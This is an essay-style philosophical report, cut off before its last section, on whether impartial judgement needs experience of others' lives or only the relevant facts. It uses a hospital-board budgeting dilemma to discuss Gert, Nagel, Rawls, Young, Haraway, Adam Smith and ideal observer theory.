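# Does Impartial Judgement Require Experience of Every Viewpoint, or Only the Relevant Facts?

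## The question and the terms it uses

Impartial judgement is judgement that does not depend on who gains or loses by it. People expect it of courts, umpires, examiners and public boards, and many modern moral philosophers treat it as part of morality. There is less agreement about what an impartial judge has to know. On one view, the relevant facts about the people concerned are enough, so long as the judge keeps personal interests out of the decision. On the rival view, nobody can weigh a person's life fairly without some grasp of what it is like to live that life, and no number of facts can supply that.

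Suppose a hospital board has money for one new programme. It can either relieve severe chronic pain in one group of patients or restore the hearing of another group. The two programmes would cost the same, treat the same number of people and work about equally well, so these figures don't settle the choice. The chair, who has never had chronic pain or lost his hearing, has the deciding vote. His file contains the patients' diagnoses, ages and test results, the likely course of each condition with and without treatment, and the patients' own answers to questionnaires. Could he choose fairly after reading that file carefully and honestly, or would he still be missing something he needs to know about these people?

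### Impartial towards whom, and in what respect

In *Impartiality*, the moral philosopher Bernard Gert (2005) argues that "impartial" is more complicated than a virtue word like "kind", because nobody can understand the claim that a person is impartial without knowing towards which group and in what respect. On his definition, an agent A is impartial in respect R towards group G exactly when A acts the same way in that respect regardless of which members of G come out better or worse. A teacher can grade her students' exams impartially and still call on the boys more often than the girls. Likewise, the chair can be impartial between the two groups of patients when he votes and partial when he decides whose letters to answer.

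The definition leaves the choice of G open, and Gert thinks it has to. Impartiality presupposes a group, so no method of picking one can be impartial. If the chair's group is the patients on the two lists, he can be perfectly impartial towards them without considering the people whom no doctor referred.

If he now tosses a coin, heads for pain relief and tails for hearing, which patients benefit does not influence his choice. He satisfies Gert's definition completely, without needing to open the file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives a more everyday example. A parent tosses a coin to decide which of two sons will inherit a family heirloom, having already promised it several times to one of them. The toss is impartial between the sons but still wrong, because it ignores the promise. Gert's own example is a baseball umpire who feels unappreciated and changes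 the width of his strike zone every three innings. He is impartial between the teams because he does not care which one this helps, but he is still a bad umpire.

Coin tosses have a serious defender in John Taurek, who imagined a choice between saving one person and saving five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his argument with a lifeguard and drowning swimmers. On Taurek's view, going straight to the five leaves the one with no chance, whereas a coin toss gives each of the six an even chance and so shows them equal respect. Many philosophers reject this, and even someone who accepts it should hesitate to apply it to the hospital patients. Every swimmer stands to lose their life, but the patients stand to lose different things, so a toss between them looks fair only to someone who already has reason to think the losses are comparable in size.

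So impartiality is not enough for good judgement. When people ask for an impartial judge, they usually also want someone who gives everyone's claims adequate consideration, which Gert's definition does not require. It is clearer to keep the word "impartiality" for his narrow sense and to name separately whatever else a good judge needs. Giving a claim adequate consideration requires knowing what is at stake in it, and people disagree about whether that knowledge requires experience or only facts.

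### No viewpoint or every viewpoint

Philosophers have pictured the impartial judge in two ways. In one, the judge has no viewpoint. Thomas Nagel calls this ideal the "view from nowhere", a conception of the world that depends on no particular person's position. The best-known related idea in political philosophy is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will turn out to be. In an early statement, *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) described the method as stepping back from one's own view and forming a new conception that includes the old view among the things it is about.

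The chair may dread pain more than most people do, or he may love music and be unable to think about deafness without thinking about losing it. He should give these facts about himself no more weight than he would give the same facts about a stranger. That leaves facts anybody could check, such as how many hours the patients sleep, how many have stopped working, and how the conditions usually progress. A different chair who set aside his own fears and attachments in the same way would be looking at the same facts.

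In the other picture, called the view from everywhere, the judge takes up every viewpoint rather than subtracting any. Ryan Muldoon gave that name to a moral stance in a book on social contract theory, which the University at Buffalo describes as focusing on diverse perspectives and leaving room for deep moral disagreement. The chair tries to occupy the position of a woman whose back pain wakes her at three every morning, then that of a man who has stopped going to family dinners because he can no longer follow the conversation, and so on through the lists. His own viewpoint counts as one among many, and he compares them only after he has taken up them all.

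Each picture has an obvious weakness. A judge who has left all positions behind may be unable to tell how bad the pain is for the woman who has it, because that is apparent from her position. A judge who goes round all the positions may learn only how a healthy man with good hearing imagines he would feel in them. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length, made both objections. She argued that nobody can adopt a point of view that is not situated somewhere, and that nobody situated somewhere can understand all the other points of view. One reply is that an unreachable ideal can still be worth approaching, for instance by listening to as many different people as possible.

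What a judge should do with his own position is a separate question from what he must know about other people's, so the two pictures match the two answers about knowledge only loosely. A chair who judges from nowhere, setting his own position aside entirely, could still think that he ought to find out what chronic pain is like, because its awfulness is part of the situation he is judging. Someone who judges from everywhere might hope to reconstruct every patient's viewpoint from a sufficiently detailed file, without needing the experience himself.

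### Mary and the deaf scientist

Factual knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, such as that the nerve is damaged or that the patient sleeps four hours a night. People can pass it on in words. Experiential knowledge is knowledge of what an experience is like for the one who has it. The standard illustration is a story that the philosopher Frank Jackson first told in 1982.

In Jackson's thought experiment, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned the complete science of colour vision from black-and-white books and television. She knows which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how the nervous system's response leads a person to say that the sky is blue. But she has never seen a colour. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red.

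In a later paper, *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) specified what Mary had been missing. All the time she was studying other people, their experiences had a feature that was conspicuous to them and hidden from her. The missing fact was not about her own experience, since she had no experience of red before her release. Jackson claimed only that Mary lacked this knowledge. She might have been able to imagine red, but he described imagination as what people fall back on when they lack knowledge. Both points apply to the chair, who may also be ignorant about other people's experiences and can certainly try to make up for it by imagining them.

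Jackson used the story to argue that the world is not entirely physical, but he gave up that conclusion in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. Philosophers still dispute what exactly Mary gains, but the consensus is that she gains something, according to Faulkner (2021) in *Communicating your point of view*. The distinction between the two kinds of knowledge requires only that she gain something.

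A less famous story from the same year, by Howard Robinson, is closer to the hospital example. It describes a deaf scientist who knows everything about the physical processes involved in hearing but, it seems, does not know what it is like to hear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* presents the case alongside Jackson's. The chair's position is nearly the reverse. He knows what it is like to hear and to live without chronic pain, which are the conditions treatment would bring about, but he has not experienced the deafness or chronic pain it would relieve. Patients who fell ill or lost their hearing as adults have experienced both of the conditions he is trying to compare.

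He has their reports in place of their experience. A report is what someone says or writes about their own experience, and medicine already treats reports as evidence in their own right. The US drug regulator, the FDA, notes in its *patient focused drug development glossary* that clinicians' ratings cannot directly assess symptoms known only to the patient, such as the intensity of pain. The US government's eCQI Resource Center, in *Patient-reported outcome (PRO)*, defines a patient-reported outcome as one that comes straight from the patient, without a clinician's interpretation. If a patient in the chair's file rates her pain at eight out of ten, he learns that she chose eight. It is harder to say whether he also learns anything about what eight is like. Faulkner points out that reading an account of childbirth does not seem to teach anyone what giving birth is like. But he adds that people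 talk to each other about their feelings all day long, and that there would be little point in this if they never conveyed anything.

### Unbiased, accurate, caring

Someone who holds that impartial judgement needs experience may mean that a judge without experience of the lives in question will be biased, will misjudge how much is at stake, or will not care enough to do the job properly. The later sections test these three claims separately. A judge can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

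Suppose the chair's sister has chronic pain and he votes for the pain programme for her sake. That is plainly bias, and more experience would hardly cure it. A chair who had spent ten years in pain himself might favour the programme even more strongly, while the coin, which has no experience, has no bias either. But inexperience could contribute to a less obvious kind of bias. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, charged Western moral theorists with treating the experience of one group, propertied or professional white men, as the model of human experience in general. A chair who has always been able to hear may likewise treat hearing as the normal human condition, without noticing that this is itself a particular viewpoint.

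A chair can be impartial and still inaccurate. Suppose he has no favourites but thinks of chronic pain as a headache that goes on too long. He would make the same mistake no matter who had the pain, so he is impartial by Gert's definition, but he is wrong about what the patients are going through. Mary's story bears most directly on this kind of error. It also raises some difficulty for Gert's view that rational and impartial people can rank evils such as death, pain and disability differently. Gert points to the US Supreme Court, where well-informed justices split without anyone having to conclude that one of them was partial. By the same reasoning, two chairs might read the same file and vote opposite ways without either being at fault. But if only one of them has lived with pain, they may disagree because the other does not fully know what he is ranking.

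A chair may understand exactly how bad both conditions are but lack sympathy, which is care and concern for another person and need not involve sharing that person's state. Empathy is imagining or sharing another's state from that person's position. The encyclopedia entry *Sympathy and Empathy* illustrates the difference with pain: with empathy I try to feel your pain, while with sympathy I know that you are in pain and have my own feelings about it. Older books may use the terms differently. Adam Smith, writing in 1759, used "sympathy" for what is now called empathy, a word that entered English only in 1909, as Ben-Moshe notes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. A nurse may have great sympathy for patients whose condition she has never had, which is some reason to doubt that concern requires experience.

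Philosophers who wanted all of these qualities in one judge invented the ideal observer, an imagined judge with perfect information and no bias, whose reactions are supposed to fix or reveal what is right. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, lists the traits that such theories often include: impartiality, knowledge of all the nonmoral facts (those that one can know without knowing what is right or wrong), and an "affective awareness" of the points of view of everyone involved. Roderick Firth, the theory's best-known modern proponent, gave his observer "omnipercipience", the power to imagine vividly every relevant experience. Listing awareness of other points of view separately suggests that complete knowledge of the facts might not include it. But "affective awareness" can mean either knowing how others feel, as the chair who wants his lunch does, or being moved by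 how they feel, which he is not.

### A judge made of text

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict and produce language from large amounts of text, including many reports by people in pain and people who have lost their hearing. It makes the question practical because it may soon advise people like the chair. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that such a system could approach impartiality by accumulating representations of many identities rather than subtracting them, as Rawls did. On Neuman's account, and on the assumption adopted here, the system would do this without direct experience of any of the lives it describes.

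## Setting aside one's own viewpoint

The hospital chair can't stop being a man with good hearing and no chronic pain in order to judge impartially, and it would be odd to ask that of anyone. Nagel and Rawls, the philosophers usually cited on this question, ask for less. Nagel's judge keeps his viewpoint and includes himself in the picture of the world he is judging. Rawls imagines people who must choose without certain information.

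### Stepping back

A man has a headache that dominates his attention, and he wants an aspirin. In the 1979 lectures, much of whose argument he carried over into *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel would have the man step back and picture the world with himself as one person among a great many, who happens to have a headache. The headache and the wish for an aspirin are still in this picture, but no longer at its centre. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, discussing Nagel's earlier book *The Possibility of Altruism*, describes the result as a conception of oneself as one person among others who are equally real.

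Nagel advises treating what we know from our own experience as data. A person gets this information directly, but he should try to handle it much as he would if it had reached him indirectly. Suppose the chair has had toothache and is tempted to judge the patients' pain by it. If he follows Nagel, he will consider the toothache alongside the patients' questionnaires, as one man's evidence about one kind of pain.

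The next question is which of the man's reasons survive the change of view. Stepping back from factual beliefs leads people to new beliefs, but stepping back from wants and plans leads them to a revised set of values. They keep some of their old reasons, drop others as mere appearances and perhaps add new ones. Nagel admits that he has no general method for this. One thinks up hypotheses and asks which is the most reasonable, given everything else one is fairly confident of. One hypothesis about the headache is that nobody has any reason to do anything about it. Another is that only the man has a reason to want it gone, which would make his reason "agent-relative". A third is that everyone has a reason to want it gone, which would make the reason "agent-neutral".

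Nagel finds the agent-neutral answer obvious and defends it with an example. A man with severe burns lies in hospital next to another burned man, who is groaning. He understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, but he asks how his neighbour's pain can give him a reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls this question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and its awfulness is the reason. The agent-relative answer also implies, oddly, that a man with a headache would have to believe that he has a reason to take an aspirin, but that there is no reason for him to have one.

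Many reasons do not survive in this form. Someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist may have as strong a reason to practise as she has to get rid of a headache, but other people have very little reason to care whether she succeeds. According to Korsgaard, Nagel held in the earlier book that every subjective reason has an objective counterpart. By 1979 he no longer thought so. He distinguishes involuntary desires, such as wanting pain to stop, which give everyone a reason, from desires that people adopt, which give reasons mainly to the people who adopt them, though he stresses that this distinction is only rough. He treats health, physical comfort and the general freedom to lead one's life in the same way as pain. So the chair has a reason to want both groups of patients treated. If one of the deaf patients hopes to play the cello again, her hope gives her a strong reason. It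 gives him only a faint one, mostly because frustration is unpleasant.

Nagel concedes part of the sceptical claim that nothing will seem to matter to a judge who steps back far enough. He accepts that someone with only a centreless picture of the world couldn't tell whether anything in it was good or bad. But a detached judge also knows how things seem to the people in the picture, and he needs their viewpoints as evidence even though he occupies none of them while he judges.

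### What detachment leaves out

Nagel expects people to be able to learn a good deal even about experience from a detached viewpoint. By observing creatures that have a sense humans lack, they might work out how the qualities of that sense are organised. They might also learn to analyse human experiences in terms that someone who had never had them could understand. A good file could do some of this for chronic pain by recording whether the pain burns or throbs, how it builds towards evening, and how much of a conversation the patient can follow while it lasts.

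Even a very complete objective account of a mind will leave something out. Nagel's example is that humans could know nearly everything about a cockroach's sense of taste and still not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it, because they can't imagine the experience from the inside. He suspects that the gap may be wider still for values and forms of life. A being with total imaginative power could understand everything, but ordinary beings have limited imaginations, so any honest objective account of minds has to include an admission that it is incomplete. Nagel kept this view in the later book, where he calls the subjectivity of consciousness "an irreducible feature of reality" in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books.

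Bernard Williams, in *A Passion for the Beyond*, his review of Nagel's 1986 book, explains that objectivity, as Nagel uses the word, is a style of understanding and does not sort things into two kinds. A patient's pain is an event in the world, as a broken leg is, and does not belong to a private realm closed to outsiders. The chair can know that she is in pain, how long it has gone on and how much she would give to be rid of it, but he lacks one way of understanding it. Lipman (2026), in *Standpoints*, a book about time and subjectivity, rejects the idea that a complete view of the facts must be either a view from nowhere or the view from some specially correct place. He argues that many phenomena can be described properly only from particular standpoints, none of which is special.

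Thomas Nagel, who named the view from nowhere, believes that anyone who had only that view would miss part of reality. Rawls offers a better model of a judge who is supposed to need only facts.

### A rule about information

Stepping back takes some mental effort, and people can do it well or badly. The veil of ignorance in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) replaces that effort with a rule. Rawls calls the people behind the veil the parties, and their hypothetical situation the original position. No party knows her class or social status, her intelligence or strength, her conception of a good life, or even her own psychological quirks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* adds social and historical circumstances to this list. The parties do know general facts about subjects such as psychology and economics, and that they all share certain fundamental interests.

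Each party is out to do well for herself and takes no interest in how the others do. Normally this would be a recipe for partiality. But a party who would like a rule that favours the rich can't tell whether she is rich, so she can protect herself only by protecting whoever she might turn out to be. As Neuman recounts, Rawls thought the parties would settle on equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow inequalities only where these benefit the least advantaged. (John Harsanyi, whose chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, arrived at utilitarianism instead.)

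The parties don't have to be kind or imagine anybody's life. They need general information and a sound grasp of their own interests. The veil even seems to exclude experiential knowledge, however valuable, because such knowledge tends to reveal who has it, and a strict veil has to remove anything that does. A party who knew what giving birth is like could work out that she is a woman with a child, and one who knew what an orchestra sounds like could rule out having been deaf from birth. Knowing the proportion of patients who stop working within five years would not tell a party who they are. Any member of the society could have had the knowledge that the veil lets through, which makes the veil the clearest model of an impartial judge who works from facts alone.

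If every party had everyone's experiential knowledge, none of them could infer anything about herself from it. The parties would then know what it is like to be in every position in society, so they would be judging from every viewpoint rather than from none.

### No viewpoint, a suspended viewpoint, no stake

People who call a judge "detached" may mean any of three things. She may lack a viewpoint, so that she doesn't see the matter from any position. She may have a viewpoint but suspend it, keeping it from influencing her reasoning. Or she may have no stake, because her decision won't leave her better or worse off. Any one of these can be true of a judge without the others.

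A retired English teacher might mark anonymous essays from a country she has never visited. Nothing in her life depends on the marks, but she loves long, ornamented sentences and marks plain writers down without noticing. Her viewpoint therefore affects her marking throughout, even though she has no stake in the result. Neuman places language models in a similar position, with no personal interest in the outcome but still with a cultural location.

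One of Nagel's examples shows the opposite combination. You and a stranger are both injured, you have a single dose of painkiller, and the stranger's pain is much more severe than yours. Nagel thinks you should give the stranger the dose. If you do, you still feel only your own pain and will suffer for the decision, so you have both a viewpoint and a stake. But you have suspended the viewpoint, because you compared how severe the two pains were and ignored whose they were.

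Someone who has a stake but no viewpoint is harder to find. Iris Marion Young (2012), in *O ideal da imparcialidade e o público cívico*, the Portuguese translation of a chapter from her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, quotes a thought experiment from Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* that comes close. Nagel imagines that all the signals from his senses have stopped, while somebody keeps him breathing, nourished and conscious. They stimulate his nerves directly to give him words and pictures about events in the world and what other people have seen and heard. He thinks he would then have a conception of the world without any perspective on it. If we also imagine that a hospital is looking after him and asks him to divide up the budget that pays for his care, he has a stake in the decision, because his life depends on it, but no viewpoint to set aside.

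Rawls's parties have an enormous stake too, since they are choosing the rules of their own lives. Not knowing what that stake is keeps them impartial, which people usually expect only of those with no stake. Anonymous marking is the closest everyday equivalent to Rawls's veil of ignorance. It keeps examiners from favouring their friends, but the teacher's love of ornament can still affect her marks. Rawls's veil would also hide her tastes from her, which no exam board knows how to do.

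### When a viewpoint passes for none

The teacher would probably say that she simply recognises good writing. Young thinks that people who aim at impartiality are especially prone to this mistake. She argues that reasoning about a real moral question requires understanding its substance, and that people always get this understanding from a particular social and historical setting. When a judge tries to abstract from every setting, he falls back on assumptions from his own and mistakes them for objective truths about human nature. Even an unselfish judge can do this, by interpreting other people's needs in his own group's terms or failing to notice them. If they protest, he thinks a special interest is complaining about the general one.

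Suppose a woman from the hearing list tells the hospital board that its questionnaire covers only how loud things sound, not how tiring it is to follow speech all day. The chair thanks her for her perspective, but doesn't notice that the questionnaire also reflects the perspective of the people who wrote it, all of whom have good hearing.

Young also objects that the veil turns many people into one, because everyone behind it reasons from the same premises and nobody hears what anyone else wants. She notes that Rawls suggests a messenger who carries proposals between the parties, so that they need not meet. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, who proposed a thicker veil, accepted that there would really be only one chooser behind it.

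Young directs her objection to taking up every viewpoint partly at the political theorist Susan Okin, who had reinterpreted the original position as empathising with people in each social position. Young argues that if anyone could empathise completely with people in very different social positions, those positions would not be different. She thinks people get beyond self-centredness by meeting others who insist that their own needs count. She would therefore leave decisions to democratic discussion among all the groups affected.

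In *Situated Knowledges*, Donna Haraway (1988) makes a related criticism of scientific ideas of objectivity. She calls the pretence of "seeing everything from nowhere" the "god trick". All seeing, she argues, depends on a particular body or instrument. An insect's compound eye and a spy satellite's camera each build up a picture in their own way, and no photograph is unmediated. People who present a picture as the view from nowhere conceal the position it came from, which in her account has typically been that of white men. Haraway still wants to keep objectivity, and she describes growing nervous about the theory that scientific claims are only moves in a power game. She proposes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". In her view, someone who admits where she is looking from becomes answerable for what she has learned to see. By this standard, the chair should want to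 know who compiled his file and why they recorded hours of sleep but not dinners spent in silence.

As Neuman summarises him, Charles Mills argued that the real social contract has often been a racial contract that organised domination, and that a theory which abstracts from this by starting with free and equal citizens may not reveal what is wrong with institutions that grew up under oppression. Neuman sees a danger here for impartial judgement, since telling people to forget race may also mean telling them to forget what racism has done to them. Suppose doctors in one part of the city have for years tended to disbelieve black patients who report severe pain, so that few of those patients reach the pain list. A chair who has all mention of race removed from the file, in order to be fair, loses the best evidence that the list is wrong.

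### Is it only detachment done badly?

A defender of detachment can accept nearly all of these examples and deny that they count against it. The teacher, for instance, hasn't stepped back from her taste in prose at all. Nagel called this error "false objectification" and warned that it too easily turns personal tastes and prejudices into cosmic values. The critics also seem to rely on the ideal they are attacking. When they object that a hearing man's assumptions have passed as neutral, they are objecting that those assumptions are partial, which is a fault only if he ought to have been less partial. Detachment can also be repeated. Once the chair notices that he has been treating hearing as the normal human condition, he can take that assumption into account, along with everything else about himself, and judge again.

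This is a good answer to the claim that the ideal is incoherent, but a weaker one to Young's account of what happens in practice, because it applies only "once the chair notices". Bad detachment feels the same as good detachment to the person doing it, and Nagel himself warns that people will sometimes think the method has produced a result when it hasn't. If the chair steps back a second time on his own, he brings the same assumptions with him and can correct only the ones he is aware of. He usually learns of the others from somebody who doesn't share them, like the woman who complained about the questionnaire. So the defence works only if the method includes listening to other people, which is a large part of what Young was asking for.

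Impartiality still matters after discussion, because someone has to vote, and a chair who has heard from both groups of patients shouldn't favour the one with the better speakers. Young rejects impartiality even as an unreachable ideal because, she argues, belief in it shields officials from challenge and makes democratic decisions look unnecessary. Her objection applies to officials who claim to be impartial already, but it is weaker against a chair who admits he isn't and asks the patients where he has gone wrong.

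Haraway's demand is easier for a defender to meet. The chair could state at the start of his written reasons that he has never had either condition, and that people with good hearing wrote the questionnaire he relied on. Readers would then know what viewpoint he was judging from. This would also be detachment in Nagel's sense, because the chair would be including himself in his account of the case.

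Mills's objection is different because Rawls's rule hides history even when it is applied correctly. Rawls does allow facts of this kind later, when officials turn the principles into laws and apply them, but by then the parties have already chosen the principles. A defender could amend the veil so that a party knows, for example, that her society once enslaved a tenth of its people, but not whether she is descended from them. She would know more and be no less impartial, because she still couldn't tilt the principles in her own favour. The amendment seems right, but accepting it means conceding that the original rule withheld more than impartiality requires. It also restores only factual knowledge. Even the amended veil would have to keep the parties from knowing what it has been like to live under racism, because that knowledge would identify the people who have it.

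### What the chair can do with it

The chair can now keep his dread of pain and his love of music from determining the vote. He can imagine that he doesn't know which list he will be on, or whether he will be on either, and stop considering how the decision would benefit people like himself. He has a reason to want both groups treated. If he has taken the critics seriously, he has also asked some patients what is missing from the file.

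The chair still doesn't know how to vote. Nagel's painkiller case is clear because Nagel stipulates that the stranger's pain is much more severe, but the chair has no such stipulation about the hospital's two lists. The veil of ignorance doesn't help either, because even if he might be on either list, he has to decide which one he would less like to be on. General facts could help somewhat. If most people who had lived with both conditions said they would rather be rid of the pain, he could use that finding without knowing what either condition is like, though he would be relying on their comparison.

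Nagel's burn ward is also a weaker analogy than it looks, because the man who asks why he should care about his neighbour is badly burned himself. When Nagel tells him that the pain in the next bed is just as awful as his own, he already knows how awful that is. Detachment only has to stop him from counting his own pain and ignoring his neighbour's. Similarly, most readers know from experience what a headache is like. Detachment works best when the judge has already had the experience in question.

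The chair has never had chronic pain or lost the ability to follow his family's conversation. He can still establish that chronic pain is bad, because anyone can learn how much the people who have it want to be rid of it. Comparing how bad the two are is harder, and may depend on exactly what each is like. On Nagel's account, people can grasp that only by having an experience or imagining it, so the chair will have to try to imagine both.

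## Taking up every viewpoint

Suppose the chair closes the file and tries to imagine having lost his hearing. He thinks of the concerts he would never enjoy again. He may be right about himself, but the first woman on the hearing list has never cared for music. She misses being able to tell from her husband's voice whether he is joking. The chair has imagined being in her situation with his own tastes instead of hers.

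### Changing places and changing persons

Adam Smith based his theory of moral judgement on imagining ourselves in other people's places. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he argued that we could never learn through our senses what our own brother was suffering on the rack, and that we can form some idea of it only through this kind of imagining. In his theory, we approve of our brother's feeling if it matches the one we arrive at this way, and disapprove if it doesn't.

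Smith begins the book by having us imagine how we would feel in another person's situation, but by the end, as Ben-Moshe points out, he has us imagine how the other person feels in it. Smith's example is a man whose only son has died. To share his grief, I imagine what I would suffer if I were really that man, with his character as well as his circumstances, rather than what I would suffer if I kept my own character and profession and had a son who died. Smith adds that a man can feel for a woman in childbirth, even though he can't imagine suffering her pains in his own person.

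To change persons with the woman on the hearing list, the chair would have to drop his love of music and take on her marriage and her sense of humour. Facts can help him a good deal with this, because she can tell him what she cares about. They help less with knowing what the silence is like for someone who cares about those things. Smith's childbirth example shows that a man can feel for a woman in labour, but he might do that while being quite wrong about how much it hurts, so the example doesn't settle whether imagination can supply the knowledge that facts leave out.

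Imagining oneself in another person's situation has its own uses. Smith noticed that we often resent an injustice on behalf of victims who don't resent it themselves, which we could hardly do if we had fully taken on their characters. A patient who has been in pain for twenty years may no longer expect to sleep through the night, and so may not think to mention poor sleep, but a chair who imagined himself waking at three every morning would think of it immediately.

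### With the eyes of a third person

Taking up each person's viewpoint doesn't produce a verdict, because the chair still has to compare the viewpoints. When he imagines being the woman with back pain, he wants the money to go to pain relief, and when he imagines being the man who can't follow the conversation at dinner, he wants it to go to hearing.

Smith explains the difficulty by describing the view from his desk. A huge stretch of woods and mountains seems to take up no more room than the little window he sees it through. To compare their real sizes, he has to move, at least in his imagination, to a place about equally far from both. Our own interests look large because, like the window, they are close to us. To weigh them against someone else's, Smith says, we must look at both "with the eyes of a third person", somebody who isn't specially attached to us or to the other party. He calls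 this person the impartial spectator.

He then imagines an earthquake that swallows up China. A humane man in Europe would express his sorrow and then sleep soundly, although he would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save his finger. His feelings are still out of proportion, but the spectator has taught him that he is only one person among many.

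On Ben-Moshe's reading, people acquire this spectator gradually. Other people judge us, and we learn to see ourselves as they do. Then we discover that some of them are misinformed or have something to gain. Since we want to deserve praise as well as receive it, we begin to imagine a spectator who is better informed and has nothing to gain. Seeing ourselves as others do also calms us, because they share our feelings less strongly than we feel them.

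Smith's judge only partly fits either the view from nowhere or the view from everywhere. Like Nagel's judge, he counts himself as one among many and stands at a distance from everybody's interests. But he first has to find out how the matter looks to each person. Ben-Moshe stresses that the judge keeps people's desires separate, whereas Rawls complained that such a spectator would merge them into one set. The judge understands each interest in the context of the life it belongs to, and then compares them.

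### Firth's observer

Smith's spectator has to know enough to judge the case at hand. Roderick Firth required far more knowledge in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his theory, calling an act right means, roughly, that any ideal observer would approve of it in a certain way.

This observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. Firth leaves out ethical facts because the observer's reactions determine them. The observer is also disinterested, meaning he has no interests that can be described only with a proper name or a word like "my". He can want people's pain to stop, but he can't have a special wish to help the chair's sister just because of who she is. He is dispassionate, which rules out emotions toward particular individuals in the same way. He is consistent, so he always reacts the same way to the same act. In all other respects he is a normal human being, although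 Firth accepted that any plausible description of him would partly describe God.

Firth then adds that the observer must be omnipercipient, meaning able to picture all the facts, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if he were perceiving them all at once. He thinks an observer without this ability might be a poor judge even if he could answer every factual question correctly. His reasons come from how people treat ordinary moral judges. We sometimes decline to judge a case because we can't properly imagine what it involves, and we trust people more if they can. He also mentions the old idea that people treat strangers worse than brothers largely because they can't imagine a stranger's joys and sorrows as vividly.

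These are reasons for two different things. Someone who declines to judge is probably afraid of getting the answer wrong, but someone who neglects strangers may already know how they feel and need to imagine it vividly only in order to care.

Omnipercipience also involves both knowing what an experience is like and having it clearly in mind. Suppose the chair had injured his back at twenty and spent a year in severe pain. He would know what such pain is like, but at fifty, sitting comfortably in the boardroom, he might recall it only faintly. Unlike Firth's observer, a human judge might have this problem even if he had once had every relevant experience.

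### Who can ask him?

Richard Brandt, another American moral philosopher, saw much merit in Firth's theory. He thought it explained, for instance, why we value the advice of people who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent. But in 1955 he questioned how anyone could find out what an ideal observer would think.

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord gave a fuller version of this objection in 1994, and argued that it led David Hume to prefer a less demanding standard. The objection is that we can't take up the observer's position, because we lack the knowledge and the mental capacities, and we can't even guess his reactions. Two people who disagree about the effects of a politician's character will disagree in the same way about how the observer would react to those effects, so appealing to him doesn't help them settle the dispute.

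Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we don't need to occupy a position to predict what someone in it will do. People can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. We can likewise give reasons for being confident that an ideal observer would disapprove of torture. Nobody has offered any reason to think that the observer's opinion of a white lie depends on the weather on some distant planet, though it's possible. Kawall also points out that the theory is an account of what makes acts right, and doesn't require people to imitate the observer when they deliberate. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child can do the right thing without thinking about ideal observers. If talking to others is the best way for people to uncover their biases, then under the theory they have every reason to do that rather than imitate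 the observer.

Hume's less demanding standard was to consider how a person's character tends to affect the people around him. Kawall doubts that this is much easier to apply, because we would still need to know people's real motives and would still disagree about who had judged from the proper point of view. He compares the two standards to running at 100 and at 150 kilometres an hour, neither of which a person can do.

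If Kawall is right, both answers to this report's main question could be partly true. The standard of right judgement might involve experience of every viewpoint, while a human judge could meet it often enough by knowing the facts and predicting well. Bats are a striking example because Nagel made them famous as animals whose experience we can't imagine.

But we can check a prediction about a bat by watching the bat, and nobody has ever checked a prediction about an ideal observer. This hardly matters in the case of torture, since everything we know supports the same prediction. The chair's prediction is harder, because the observer's choice of programme would depend on exactly how bad each condition is.

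Kawall advises looking to people of exceptional moral character in hard cases. His main example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and in 1933 opened a house in New York for homeless people. Day never seems to have treated bizarre facts as morally relevant, which is some evidence that a virtuous ideal observer wouldn't either. But Kawall also credits her with extensive and intimate knowledge of the poor and unemployed, so her example gives only weak support to the view that a judge can do without such knowledge. It does support the idea that other people can draw on some of her knowledge.

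Ben-Moshe responds differently, by asking less of the observer. His modest version of the theory keeps Smith's spectator, who needs only impartiality, Smith's kind of empathy and enough knowledge to judge the case. People form this spectator from their dealings with one another, so he isn't a complete stranger to them.

An impartial spectator may share the prejudices of the person who imagines him. A slaveholder's spectator, for example, might be scrupulously fair only among slaveholders. Ben-Moshe describes how that could change. As the slaveholder learns more about the people he has enslaved and imagines himself in their situation, his idea of whose interests matter begins to shift, which makes it easier for him to imagine being one of them. Eventually he sees their interests and perspectives as equal to his own.

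Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In an essay of 1788, Newton answered claims that Africans were savages by recalling that he had often slept alone in their towns, in a house full of trade goods, with only a mat for a door. He also asked readers to consider the captive men on his ships. Many had never seen the sea before, and they often believed that their captors meant to eat them, so nobody should expect them to submit quietly. Both passages report facts, and Newton plainly hoped that these would help his readers imagine the Africans' viewpoint. His own life shows that experience of ill-treatment doesn't automatically lead a person to take up the viewpoint of others who suffer it. As a young man he was an ill-treated servant in a slave trader's household in West Africa, and he later captained slave ships.

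The modest theory makes the standard easier to reach, though reaching it can still be hard. Ben-Moshe concedes that a complicated political decision may require more information than any ordinary human can handle. The hospital board's decision is much smaller, and more information isn't the main thing the chair lacks.

### Visiting other standpoints

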